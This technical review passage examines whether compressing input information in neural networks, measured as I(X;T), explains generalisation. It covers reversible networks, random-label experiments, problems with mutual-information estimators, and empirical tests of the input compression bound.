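Any one-to-one recoding of T leaves I(X;T) and I(Y;T) unchanged. Amjad and Geiger use this fact to construct pairs of networks that score the same on the information bottleneck objective, although one is plainly better. In one pair, the inputs fall into four separate regions along a line, and the two classes alternate from region to region. The table gives illustrative values of T for two such networks.

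| Region | Class | T in the first network | T in the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the regions are equally likely, both representations have 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. A decoder that predicts class 1 whenever T exceeds ½ is always right with the first network but right only half the time with the second, which needs a decoder with three thresholds.

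Another pair of networks has the same mutual information but differs in robustness. Each input has two coordinates. Class 0 lies along the horizontal axis between 0 and ½, and class 1 lies along the vertical axis between ½ and 1. One network adds the coordinates and uses a threshold of 0.5, while the other uses only the vertical coordinate, with a threshold of 0.25. If noise moves a class 1 input from (0, 0.5) to (0.05, 0.4), the sum drops to 0.45 and the first network assigns the input to class 0. The second still classifies it correctly because 0.4 is above 0.25.

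Amjad and Geiger cite a link between robustness and generalisation to suggest that the objective cannot measure generalisation either. Their examples assume a known distribution, so they have no training set and no generalisation gap, but a training set is easy to add. Let X be uniform over the whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁰ − 1, and let the label be 1 for the upper half. One encoder copies X, and the other applies a random shuffle of the 2²⁰ values, fixed before training. I(X;T) is 20 bits for both.

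If the decoder gives each new input the label of the training example with the closest representation, the training error is 0 for both encoders with 1,000 training examples. On new data, the decoder is wrong on about 0.05% of inputs with the first encoder, all near the boundary between the classes, and on about half with the second. The generalization gaps are therefore about 0.0005 and 0.5.

The input compression bound cannot distinguish these two cases because it covers every possible table from values of T to labels, and shuffling the values leaves the set of all tables unchanged. The arrangement of the values matters when the decoder gives nearby representations the same label, as neural networks usually do, because such a decoder can implement far fewer of these tables.

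### Networks that keep the whole input

If a small I(X;T) were necessary for good results on new data, a network that discards nothing should do badly. Networks close to this description already existed for a practical reason. Training normally stores the values of every layer, which takes a lot of memory, but a reversible network can recompute them from the next layer. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, split the values of a layer into two groups, x₁ and x₂, and compute

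y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂),
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁).

Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁),
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂).

F and G need not be invertible. If both square their input, the pair (3, −2) becomes (7, 47), and the original pair can be recovered from 47 − 49 = −2 and 7 − 4 = 3, even though squaring alone maps 2 and −2 to the same number.

On ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the reversible network (RevNet) misclassified 23.10% of test images, and an ordinary network of about the same size (a ResNet) misclassified 23.01%. On CIFAR-10, the largest RevNet misclassified 5.17% and the largest ResNet 5.24%. RevNet is an imperfect test, however, because a handful of its layers discard information when they reduce the image's resolution.

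Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) removed this exception with *i-RevNet*. The network reduces the resolution by rearranging each 2 × 2 block of positions into a single position with four times as many channels. It keeps all the information in the input until the final step, where it averages over positions and projects the result onto the 1,000 classes. They trained an injective version, which pads the input with zeros to make its layers wider, and a bijective version, in which each layer has exactly as many values as the input.

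| Network | Keeps the whole input by design | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet, 56 layers | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, injective | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

These are test errors. Training error cannot be negative, so the gap is at most the test error. That limits it to 0.25 for the injective version and 0.27 for the bijective one. With the empirical I(X;T) at its maximum, the input compression formula gives 0.71 for both.

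In exact arithmetic, many ordinary networks also keep the whole input, but the details that distinguish two inputs might survive only in digits too small to matter, so these networks could still compress the input in practice. In i-RevNet, the details survive at usable precision. Running the bijective version backwards reproduced ImageNet validation images with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

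Jacobsen and colleagues explain the good results geometrically. They trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier at successive depths of the bijective network, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. Both became more accurate with depth, much as in an ordinary ResNet. At the final layer, accuracy dropped significantly only when they kept about 200 or fewer principal components (the directions in which the values vary most). So the network concentrates the information that matters for the label in a small part of the representation and keeps the rest.

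Adilova and colleagues point out that reversible networks generalise very well even though they have very little capacity for neural collapse, so extremely tight clusters are not necessary either.

### Later invertible models

Reversible designs have since spread to larger models. *Reversible Column Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents one as an alternative to the information bottleneck. The network consists of several copies of a sub-network, called columns, joined by invertible connections. The largest model reached 90.0% accuracy on ImageNet after pretraining on a larger private dataset, and a smaller one reached 88.2% after pretraining on a public extension of ImageNet.

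The extra data rule out a direct comparison with the 2018 results. The design is also not fully invertible, because reducing the resolution inside a column can still discard information. To limit this loss, Cai and colleagues train some of the columns to reconstruct the input image, which is the opposite of penalising I(X;T). In *Reversible Vision Transformers* (2023), Mangalam, Fan and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary vision transformers with up to 15.5 times less memory. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends reversible designs to language models, including existing models converted by further training.

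Standard language models turn out to keep their whole input without any special design. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study transformers of the usual decoder-only type, which predict the next word or word fragment (token) of a text. They take T to be the representation at the last token, and prove that with probability one all prompts up to the maximum length have different representations. The proof has three steps:

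1. With smooth activation functions, the distance between the representations of two prompts is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
2. For any two prompts, some choice of weights separates them, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly drawn weights therefore separate them with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set with no volume, so the separation survives any finite number of training steps. The theorem requires step sizes between 0 and 1.

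I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of the prompts both at random initialisation and after training. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but in billions of comparisons on six existing language models, no two prompts had the same representation. The paper's algorithm recovered the exact prompt from the representations at every position in a layer.

The result has exceptions, such as when two tokens share an embedding or the weights are rounded coarsely. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also notes that transformers are not strictly invertible, because they are built from many-to-one operations, and calls them invertible only on a restricted set of inputs. This restriction does not affect I(X;T), which depends only on inputs that occur with positive probability.

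### True labels and random labels

I(X;T) can be just as large when a network has only memorised its training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, then trained the same architectures with the same settings after replacing every label with a random one. The table shows results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common methods of reducing overfitting.

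| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | True | 100% | 85.75% | 0.14 |
| Inception (small version) | Random | 100% | 9.78% | 0.90 |
| AlexNet (small version) | True | 100% | 76.07% | 0.24 |
| AlexNet (small version) | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% | 0.90 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.39% | 0.48 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.48% | 0.90 |

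Zhang and colleagues did not measure mutual information, but any hidden layer that gives each of the 50,000 images its own representation has the maximum empirical (plug-in) I(X;T) of 15.6 bits. For such a layer, the input compression formula gives about 0.71 in all six rows. This is five times the actual gap for Inception with true labels, but below the gap of 0.90 for random labels. The formula assumes two classes. The version for ten classes gives 1.07, which is valid in every row but vacuous, because no gap can exceed 1.

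Zhang and colleagues also varied the fraction of labels they randomised. As it increased, Inception's test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing, while its training error stayed at zero. The plug-in estimate stays at 15.6 bits throughout, as long as the layer still separates all images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

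According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), these results are evidence against the idea that large networks generalise because they can effectively represent only simple functions. If that were so, training on random labels should have led to a high training error.

A theorem in the 2016 paper shows how a single representation can serve for any set of labels. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction works as follows:

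1. Use d weights to project each input onto a line, chosen so that the n training inputs land on different points.
2. Give each of the n hidden units a threshold just below one of these points. The first unit is then active for all n examples, the second for all but the lowest, and so on.
3. Find the n output weights one after another, starting with the lowest point. Each new weight corrects the prediction for one more example without disturbing the earlier ones.

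The labels affect only the third step. The encoder is identical for true and random labels, so I(X;T) is also identical, for any input distribution and estimator.

For example, let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true label be 1 above ½, and let each threshold lie just above the previous training point. The network then joins neighbouring training labels with straight lines. It is wrong on about 0.001% of new inputs after training on 50,000 true labels, and on half of them after training on coin-flip labels.

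The weight information I(S;W) does depend on the labels, as it did for the label-storing encoder. Here it is at least 166,000 bits for random labels, but has no such minimum for true labels if the image determines the label.

### How much of its input each layer preserves

Because I(X;T) stays at its maximum as long as T keeps all inputs distinct, it is more practical to measure how well a simple decoder can reconstruct the input. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi measured this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it and fitted a linear decoder to predict the patch from the output. Recoverability is the share of the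 variance in patches from 8,000 other images that the decoder reproduces.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell with depth across the layers with filters larger than one pixel, from near 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measure this as the number of directions that hold 98% of the variance of the patches, divided by the number of output channels. Layers with a ratio below 1 had a recoverability near 1 at any depth. In ResNet50, four layers of identical shape had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.

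Training affected recoverability much less than the architecture did. In 13 networks, four of them trained on CIFAR images, the researchers replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and averaged the change in recoverability over the layers of each network. Average recoverability was lower with the trained weights in ten networks, and the difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.10 to +0.04. Small averages can hide opposing effects. In ResNet50, copying only the directions of the trained filters onto random weights raised recoverability by 0.035, whereas copying only their relative strengths lowered it by 0.021.

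The study did not compare recoverability with test accuracy or the generalisation gap, so we still don't know whether it tracks generalisation. The closest evidence comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. In the last layer of ResNet18, recoverability was 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.49 for CIFAR-100. Random weights applied to the same patches gave nearly the same average difference between the datasets, so the difference comes from the inputs that reach the layers rather than from what the layers' own weights learned. Comparing networks trained on true and random labels would be a more direct test, but the study did not include one.

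Recoverability cannot directly replace I(X;T) in a bound, because it concerns each layer's own input rather than the network's input and gives more weight to high-variance directions. In an exact calculation for Gaussian patches, the trained filters of one ResNet18 layer carried 206 bits about their input, while random filters carried 261. In two deeper layers the trained filters also carried less information than random ones, but they allowed a better reconstruction at low noise. Unlike mutual information, recoverability with a linear decoder changes when T is re-coded, so it can at least reflect changes in how T is arranged.

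### Whether compression can still help

These cases do not show that compression is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues claim only that losing information is not necessary for good generalisation. The experiments with random labels compare two different learning problems, and a bound that covers every possible labelling must give both the same value. A defender of compression can therefore make a weaker claim, that on one problem, with everything else equal, merging more inputs of the same class reduces overfitting.

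This claim is true in simple cases. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved that when the encoder is fixed in advance, low entropy reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose T takes 2²⁰ equally likely values, half for each class, and the decoder is a lookup table that answers 0 for any value not in the training data. After 1,000 examples, the table contains about 0.1% of the values and is wrong on nearly half of new inputs. If an encoder fixed before training merges values of the same class until 1,024 remain, the table contains about 62% of them and its error drops to 0.19. The training error is 0 in both cases, so compressing from 20 bits to 10 reduces the generalization gap from 0.50 to 0.19.

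The i-RevNet results are at best weak evidence that discarding information helps trained networks. The bijective i-RevNet, which keeps the whole input, had an error rate 1.5 percentage points higher than a RevNet with about as many parameters, but Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the difference to narrower early layers and limited tuning. The wider, injective version also keeps the whole input and did slightly better than the RevNet, though it needed about six times as many parameters.

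## What estimates of the mutual information measure

Testing whether compression reduces overfitting requires a value for I(X;T). In a deterministic network the exact value is infinite or the same for almost all weights, so researchers calculate the mutual information between X and an altered version of T. They round the activations, assume noise that the network doesn't have, or build a network that is noisy. The result is finite, but it depends on the size of the rounding or noise as well as on the network.

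### Rounding one neuron

Binning replaces each activation with the interval (bin) it falls into. The binned T is discrete, so its mutual information with X is its entropy.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, calculated this entropy exactly for one neuron. The input X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron computes tanh(wX), and 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1. The table gives the estimate in bits for these bins, a coarser set and a finer set.

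| Weight w | 6 bins | 30 bins | 3,000 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 2.64 | 9.26 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 4.88 | 11.52 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 2.04 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.47 |

The exact information is infinite in every row, but the estimate with 30 bins rises from 2.64 to 4.88 bits as the weight w increases, then falls to 1.15. When w is small, the activations are close to zero and fill only a few bins. When w is large, the neuron saturates, meaning that nearly all its activations are close to −1 or 1, and little more than the sign of the input can be recovered from the bin. Between w = 1 and w = 100, the estimate falls by 1.5 bits with 6 bins, 3.7 bits with 30 bins, and 10 bits with 3,000 bins.

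The estimate also depends on where the bins are placed. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins equally wide in wX instead of in tanh(wX), the estimate kept rising as the weight grew. For a ReLU neuron and bins of fixed width, the estimate rises without limit, because half of the inputs stay in the zero bin while the other half spread over more and more bins.

Training usually starts from small weights and increases them. The estimated information in a tanh network can therefore rise and then fall even if the network discards no information.

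### Assumed noise, real noise and learned bounds

Kernel density estimation assumes that Gaussian noise of a chosen variance σ² blurs each activation. If a layer's activations for P inputs are h₁, …, h_P, the noisy T is a mixture of P Gaussians, one centred on each activation. The entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula, so Saxe and colleagues used a bound that depends on the distances between activations:

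I(X;T) ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/P) Σⱼ exp(−|hᵢ − hⱼ|² / 2σ²)].

Replacing σ² with 4σ² gives a lower bound. Suppose a single unit has the activations 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1 for four inputs. With σ² = 0.1, as Saxe and colleagues chose, the information lies between 0.64 and 1.02 bits, because the noise hides the differences of 0.1. With σ² = 0.0001, the four activations are easy to tell apart and both bounds give 2 bits. The estimate is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that stay distinct at the chosen noise level.

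If the noise is part of the network, I(X;T) describes the network as it runs, but it is still hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues, who add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, proved that their estimator's error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. In one small network, their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 1.2 bits. They used 4 million, having checked that more samples did not change the estimate.

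A variational bound replaces an unknown distribution with a learned one. In their 2026 paper, Adilova and colleagues used such a bound for networks trained with the conditional entropy bottleneck, an objective that penalises I(X;T|Y). The encoder maps each input to a Gaussian distribution e(t|x) over representations, and a small additional network learns a distribution q(t|y) for each class. Let p(t|y) be the true distribution of T within a class, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. On average over the data,

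D(e(t|x) ‖ q(t|y)) = I(X;T|Y) + D(p(t|y) ‖ q(t|y)).

The last term is never negative, so the left-hand side is an upper bound on the information. Suppose T has one coordinate and, within a class, the encoder's means and its noise both have variance 1. Then T has variance 2 within the class, and I(X;T|Y) is 0.5 bits. If q has the right mean but a variance of 8, the bound is 0.96 bits. A change in the bound during training can therefore come from a change in how well q fits.

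For networks with continuous dropout, Adilova and colleagues estimated H(T) and H(T|X) with two learned distributions and subtracted the second from the first. Each estimate is too high on average, so the difference can be too high or too low. They argue that the error in H(T|X) is usually much larger, which would make the result a lower bound on the mutual information, but they do not prove it.

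### The dispute over compression during training

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks compress their inputs during training. They trained 50 small tanh networks from different random starting weights, with layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, on a two-class task with 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs. To estimate mutual information, they divided each unit's output range into 30 bins. In the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' mutual information with the label rose. Over the following thousands of epochs, their mutual information with the input fell.

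Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information about the input to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Once the training error is small, the updates are mostly noise and the weights move randomly. They argued that this random movement maximises H(X|T), which minimises I(X;T), and called the resulting compression "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

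In work first presented in 2018, Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result with the original code and then changed the activation function to ReLU. With 100 bins covering the full range of activations, the estimated information in the ReLU layers never fell. The kernel density estimate showed the same difference between the two activation functions in a larger network trained on handwritten digits. They concluded that the fall in estimated information came from binning units that saturate, as in the one-neuron example.

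They also tested whether the randomness of the batches causes the compression. Gradient descent on the whole training set, which uses no random batches, produced about the same compression in tanh networks. The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering produces a distribution of weights across training runs, whereas H(X|T) depends on the distribution of inputs for one fixed set of weights. A typical set of weights produced by random wandering need not maximise H(X|T).

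Changing only the measurement could remove the compression. With bins of equal width in the units' net input, most layers of the same tanh network showed no compression. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information in most layers stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits, and only the smallest late layers lost information, near the end of training.

Saxe and colleagues found one kind of compression in a linear network whose task depended on only 30 of its 100 inputs. The information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but the total information about the input did not fall. The compression happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate later phase. The kind of compression that the theory predicts can therefore occur without a fall in total I(X;T).

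Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the 2017 experiment with real noise of standard deviation 0.005 in each hidden unit, so that I(X;T) could change. It fell in some tanh layers, when representations of the same class clustered so tightly that the noise made them hard to tell apart. When the weight matrices were constrained to stay close to orthonormal, most units did not saturate, the clusters did not form, and I(X;T) no longer fell.

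Compression can also occur without saturation. A linear version of the network clustered its inputs and lost information, and so did a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which never saturates. In the deterministic network, the entropy of the binned activations also varied with the clustering. The 2017 experiment therefore detected a real change in the network, but the change was geometric compression rather than a loss of mutual information.

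*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev et al., 2019) instead fitted the estimator to the activations at each epoch. According to *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), the 2019 paper found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average, and compression became visible with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Depending on the random starting weights, the estimate could fall and then rise, rise and then fall, only rise, or stay constant.

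Their binned estimates are hard to interpret because the bin boundaries are percentiles of the activations, so every bin holds an equal share of them. For one neuron with no repeated values, the estimate equals the logarithm of the number of bins at every weight. An estimate can fall only if activations coincide, as when a ReLU unit outputs 0 for many inputs, or if units in the same layer become more alike.

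Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, six observed compression, five found none and nine had mixed results. Geiger argues that results from different estimators can neither confirm nor contradict one another, because the estimators measure different quantities under the same name. Estimates can also violate the data processing inequality, which holds for the true mutual information. In one network, a layer of 12 units had a higher estimate of I(X;T) than the layer of 2 units that fed it, because 12 units have far more possible combinations of bins.

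Some estimates are wrong. In one study that Geiger reviews, a network recognised handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy, yet a kernel density estimate put the information between its last layer and the label at about 1 bit. With ten equally common digits, that accuracy requires at least 3 bits. Geiger attributes the discrepancy to poorly chosen settings or too little data.

Later work is consistent with this view. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the comparison with five activation functions and found that the binned information fell only for tanh. They still used binning because other estimators would be too slow and unstable to run at every epoch. Their own measure, which fell for all five functions, is a different quantity based on how much the input features reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately.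 *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes the finite values in such plots to an extra modelling choice.

The fall in the binned estimate for small tanh networks is therefore easy to reproduce, but the exact I(X;T) does not fall with it, and the fall does not happen in training generally. A cleaner test needs networks whose exact I(X;T) is finite.

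### How many samples a layer needs

Networks with discrete activations meet this condition without binning or added noise. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, studied networks that store their activations in a few bits, and other researchers have used binary networks, in which each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. The entropy of T must still be estimated from a limited number of inputs.

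The plug-in estimate, which uses the observed frequencies, cannot exceed log₂ N for N samples, and it reaches this value when every sample produces a different pattern. The table gives the average plug-in estimate, in bits, for a layer of independent binary neurons that are each on half the time. The layer's true entropy is one bit per neuron.

| Neurons (true entropy in bits) | 800 samples | 10,000 samples |
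|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.88 | 6.99 |
| 10 | 8.97 | 9.92 |
| 14 | 9.60 | 12.75 |
| 20 | 9.64 | 13.28 |

At 20 neurons, both estimates are within 0.01 bits of log₂ N, so they measure the sample size, not the layer. They would barely change if the layer compressed from 20 bits to 16.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, derived a limit on layer width from this. For K possible patterns, the plug-in estimate needs a number of samples of order K²/log²K. By this rule, 800 samples, roughly the size of the validation set for the 2017 task, are enough for about seven binary neurons. The 10,000 samples in the standard test set of handwritten digits are enough for about ten.

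By the same rule, many earlier results are unreliable. One study of binary networks used layers of 20 neurons, which have about a million possible patterns, but its dataset has only 70,000 images. Eight units of 8 bits each, a case relevant to the work of Lorenzen and colleagues, have about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and the rule requires about 10³⁵ samples. A layer that uses few of its possible patterns would need far fewer samples, but confirming this would require knowing its entropy beforehand. Estimates close to log₂ N early in training suggest that the layer uses too many patterns for a reliable estimate.

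Nothnagel and Geiger then trained 375 binary networks on four datasets and analysed their narrow layers. In a large majority of the experiments, the average information over the last 50 epochs was at least 25% below the highest value during training. In one network for handwritten digits, the information in the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer's patterns had mostly collapsed to one per digit. This network really did discard information, because a binary layer can map different inputs to exactly the same pattern.

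In the examples of these networks that Nothnagel and Geiger plot, the information was highest in the first epoch, without the initial rise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described. A binary network with random weights produces random patterns, whereas a tanh network with small random weights produces activations near zero that fill only a few bins. The initial rise in binned estimates may therefore also be an effect of the bins. The 25% figure does not depend on a late fall, since a network counts as compressed even if its information is rising again at the end of training.

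Other networks with finite information do not compress. Geiger's review describes binary networks with random activations, for which researchers could calculate I(X;T) directly from the known probabilities. I(X;T) increased throughout training on the 2017 task, even when the training objective penalised it.

The sample limit is severe for networks of practical size. Nothnagel and Geiger expect better estimators to work for slightly wider layers, but not for layers as wide as those in current networks with the usual datasets. Spiridonov and colleagues similarly note that an estimator designed for convolutional networks did not scale to widely used architectures such as ResNet.

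### Strong noise and tight clusters

The 2026 paper by Adilova and colleagues separates mutual information from geometric compression in a toy model with two sources of variation. The encoder places the inputs of each class around a class centre with standard deviation σ_z in each of two dimensions, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_n. Each dimension contributes ½ log₂(1 + σ_z²/σ_n²) bits, so

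I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + σ_z²/σ_n²).

Only the ratio of σ_z² to σ_n² matters. To measure geometric compression, Adilova and colleagues divide the variance within classes by the squared distance between class centres, averaged over pairs of classes. A small value means the clusters are tight and well separated. For two classes whose centres are 2 apart, this measure is (σ_z² + σ_n²)/2, which depends on their sum, not their ratio.

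| Spread of the encoder σ_z | Noise σ_n | I(X;T\|Y) in bits | Variance within classes relative to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 13.3 | 0.005 |

The third and fourth rows have the same low information for different reasons. In the third, strong noise makes it hard to tell which input produced T and also makes the classes overlap. In the fourth, the encoder maps each class to a tight cluster, and only this counts as geometric compression. The clusters in the last row are equally tight, but the noise is so weak that T still gives 13.3 bits about the input beyond its label.

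The same difference appears in trained networks. Adilova and colleagues trained around 500 models with eight architectures. In the networks with a conditional entropy bottleneck, they varied how strongly the objective favoured accuracy over compression. Networks with more mutual information had tighter clusters, and the rank correlation between the information and the measure of spread was −0.75 on the training data. Networks with this bottleneck lower their information mainly by adding noise, which spreads the clusters out. Goldfeld and colleagues found the opposite relation because they kept the noise fixed and let the encoder move the representations.

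In the networks with continuous dropout, the overall correlation was weaker, at −0.46, and its sign depended on the training settings. It was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three sets of models that Adilova and colleagues compared. They suspect that how well a network generalises affects both the information and the clustering, but they did not test this.

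## Experiments on whether low mutual information goes with less overfitting

Researchers have tested the link between I(X;T) and overfitting in two ways. Some train many networks with different settings, estimate I(X;T) in each, and check whether those with lower I(X;T) overfit less. Others penalise I(X;T) during training and see whether the results improve. Four large studies took the first approach.

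| Study | Networks | Estimate of I(X;T) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | Thousands of infinitely wide networks per dataset | Upper bound calculated from a known Gaussian distribution | Training accuracy minus test accuracy |
| Kawaguchi and colleagues | 360 small noisy networks, 540 ResNets and 216 small networks with binned activations | Gaussian noise (built in or assumed), or bins | Test loss minus training loss |
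| Nothnagel and Geiger | 375 binary networks | Plug-in | Validation accuracy |
| Adilova and colleagues | About 500 noisy networks in eight setups | Variational bound, or difference of two estimated entropies | Accuracy, and training accuracy minus test accuracy |

The choice of outcome matters, because a network that learns nothing looks bad by its validation accuracy and good by its gap.

### How often the bound held

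Galloway and colleagues ran what they believe was the first empirical test of the input compression bound, in a 2022 preprint published in a journal in 2023. They studied ensembles of infinitely wide networks. For a given input, the outputs across such an ensemble follow a Gaussian distribution that can be calculated exactly. This variation acts as noise, so I(X;T) is finite. Training the ensemble amounts to kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities between examples.

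Galloway and colleagues trained networks to tell two classes of images apart, using 250 to 2,000 training examples. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT (satellite photographs). In the first experiment, they chose the depth, activation function, regularisation strength and training set size at random and evaluated every network at five points during training. The second experiment covered all 45 pairs of classes and evaluated the networks only after training converged. They calculated I(X;T) from the training inputs alone and discarded networks whose upper estimate of it exceeded the logarithm of the number of training examples.

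They set δ to 0.05, so the gap should stay below the bound in about 95% of cases.

| Dataset | Bound held, during training | Bound held, after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| SVHN | 44.5% | 27.0% |

On SVHN the bound failed for almost three quarters of the converged networks. The proof covers only a fixed encoder, but these networks learned their representations from the training data, so the 95% guarantee did not apply to them.

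The bound held more often for accurate networks, including 94% of the converged SVHN networks with a test accuracy of at least 80% and 96% of the CIFAR-10 networks with at least 87%. This is partly automatic, because a network with a test accuracy of at least 87% cannot have a gap above 0.13. Selecting on test accuracy also requires test data, which a bound is supposed to make unnecessary. When Galloway and colleagues instead selected networks with a training accuracy of 100% in the first experiment, the bound held for all of them on four datasets (though SVHN had only 20 such networks) and for 72.6% on CIFAR-10.

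For some networks, the bound was valid and close to the gap. One CIFAR-10 network trained on 1,966 examples had a gap of 0.056 and a bound of 0.076, and an SVHN network had a gap of 0.246 and a bound of 0.280. For each dataset, Galloway and colleagues picked the network with the smallest bound among the three most accurate. A EuroSAT network picked the same way had a bound of 0.256 but did slightly better on test images than on training images.

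### The same networks with random labels

Galloway and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 1,000 EuroSAT images with either true or random labels. The table uses their upper estimate of I(X;T), converted to bits.

| Regularisation | Labels | I(X;T) in bits | Bound | Training accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | True | 7.7 | 0.33 | 97.9% | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | Random | 5.4 | 0.16 | 71.3% | 0.21 |
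| 0.01 | True | 9.5 | 0.60 | 99.5% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | Random | 8.2 | 0.39 | 89.7% | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | True | 10.7 | 0.90 | 100% | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | Random | 12.9 | 1.98 | 100% | 0.50 |

At the two stronger regularisation settings, the network with random labels has less information about its input and a far larger gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its gap also exceeds the bound at both settings. Galloway and colleagues point out that the bound need not hold here, because the training and test labels come from different distributions. But a network trained on random binary labels is wrong half the time whether the test labels are true or random, so its gap would be the same if the distributions matched.

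At the weakest setting, both networks fit their training labels perfectly, and the one trained on random labels has more information. The upper estimates in these two rows are unreliable because they exceed log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, but the lower estimates are also higher for random labels, at 9.2 bits against 8.3. Galloway and colleagues conclude that one must compare networks with equal training accuracy, since higher accuracy generally requires more information.

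They also found that a test with random labels, which uses only training data, can help predict when the bound will fail. On EuroSAT, the bound held in only 68% and 72% of cases for two of the nine class pairs. For these two pairs, a network lost the ability to fit random labels while still fitting the true ones only when its bound was very small. Across the nine pairs, the bound at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the share of cases where the bound held.

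The experiments used Kendall's τ to test whether a smaller bound goes with a smaller gap. τ is the share of pairs of networks ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. Among networks that fitted their training data perfectly, τ ranged from 0.19 on CIFAR-10 to 0.39 on FashionMNIST, so the bound put about 60% to 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, where training accuracy varied, training accuracy alone ranked the gaps better than the bound did, judged by the median over the class pairs.

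Regularisation strength had the clearest effect. In one EuroSAT task, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered the bound from 0.50 to 0.15 and the gap on noisy test images from 0.38 to 0.10. Stronger regularisation might have reduced both independently, so this result does not show that less information caused the smaller gap.

### Small noisy networks

Kawaguchi and colleagues asked whether I(X;T) predicts the generalization gap when it is roughly the same in all networks. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, with 50 training points and 250 test points. The second-to-last layer computes a mean and a variance for each input and draws T from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance, so I(X;T) is finite. A constraint during training held the estimated I(X;T) near 1.5, about half the value reached without the constraint. They analysed the 180 networks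 that reached a training accuracy of at least 85%.

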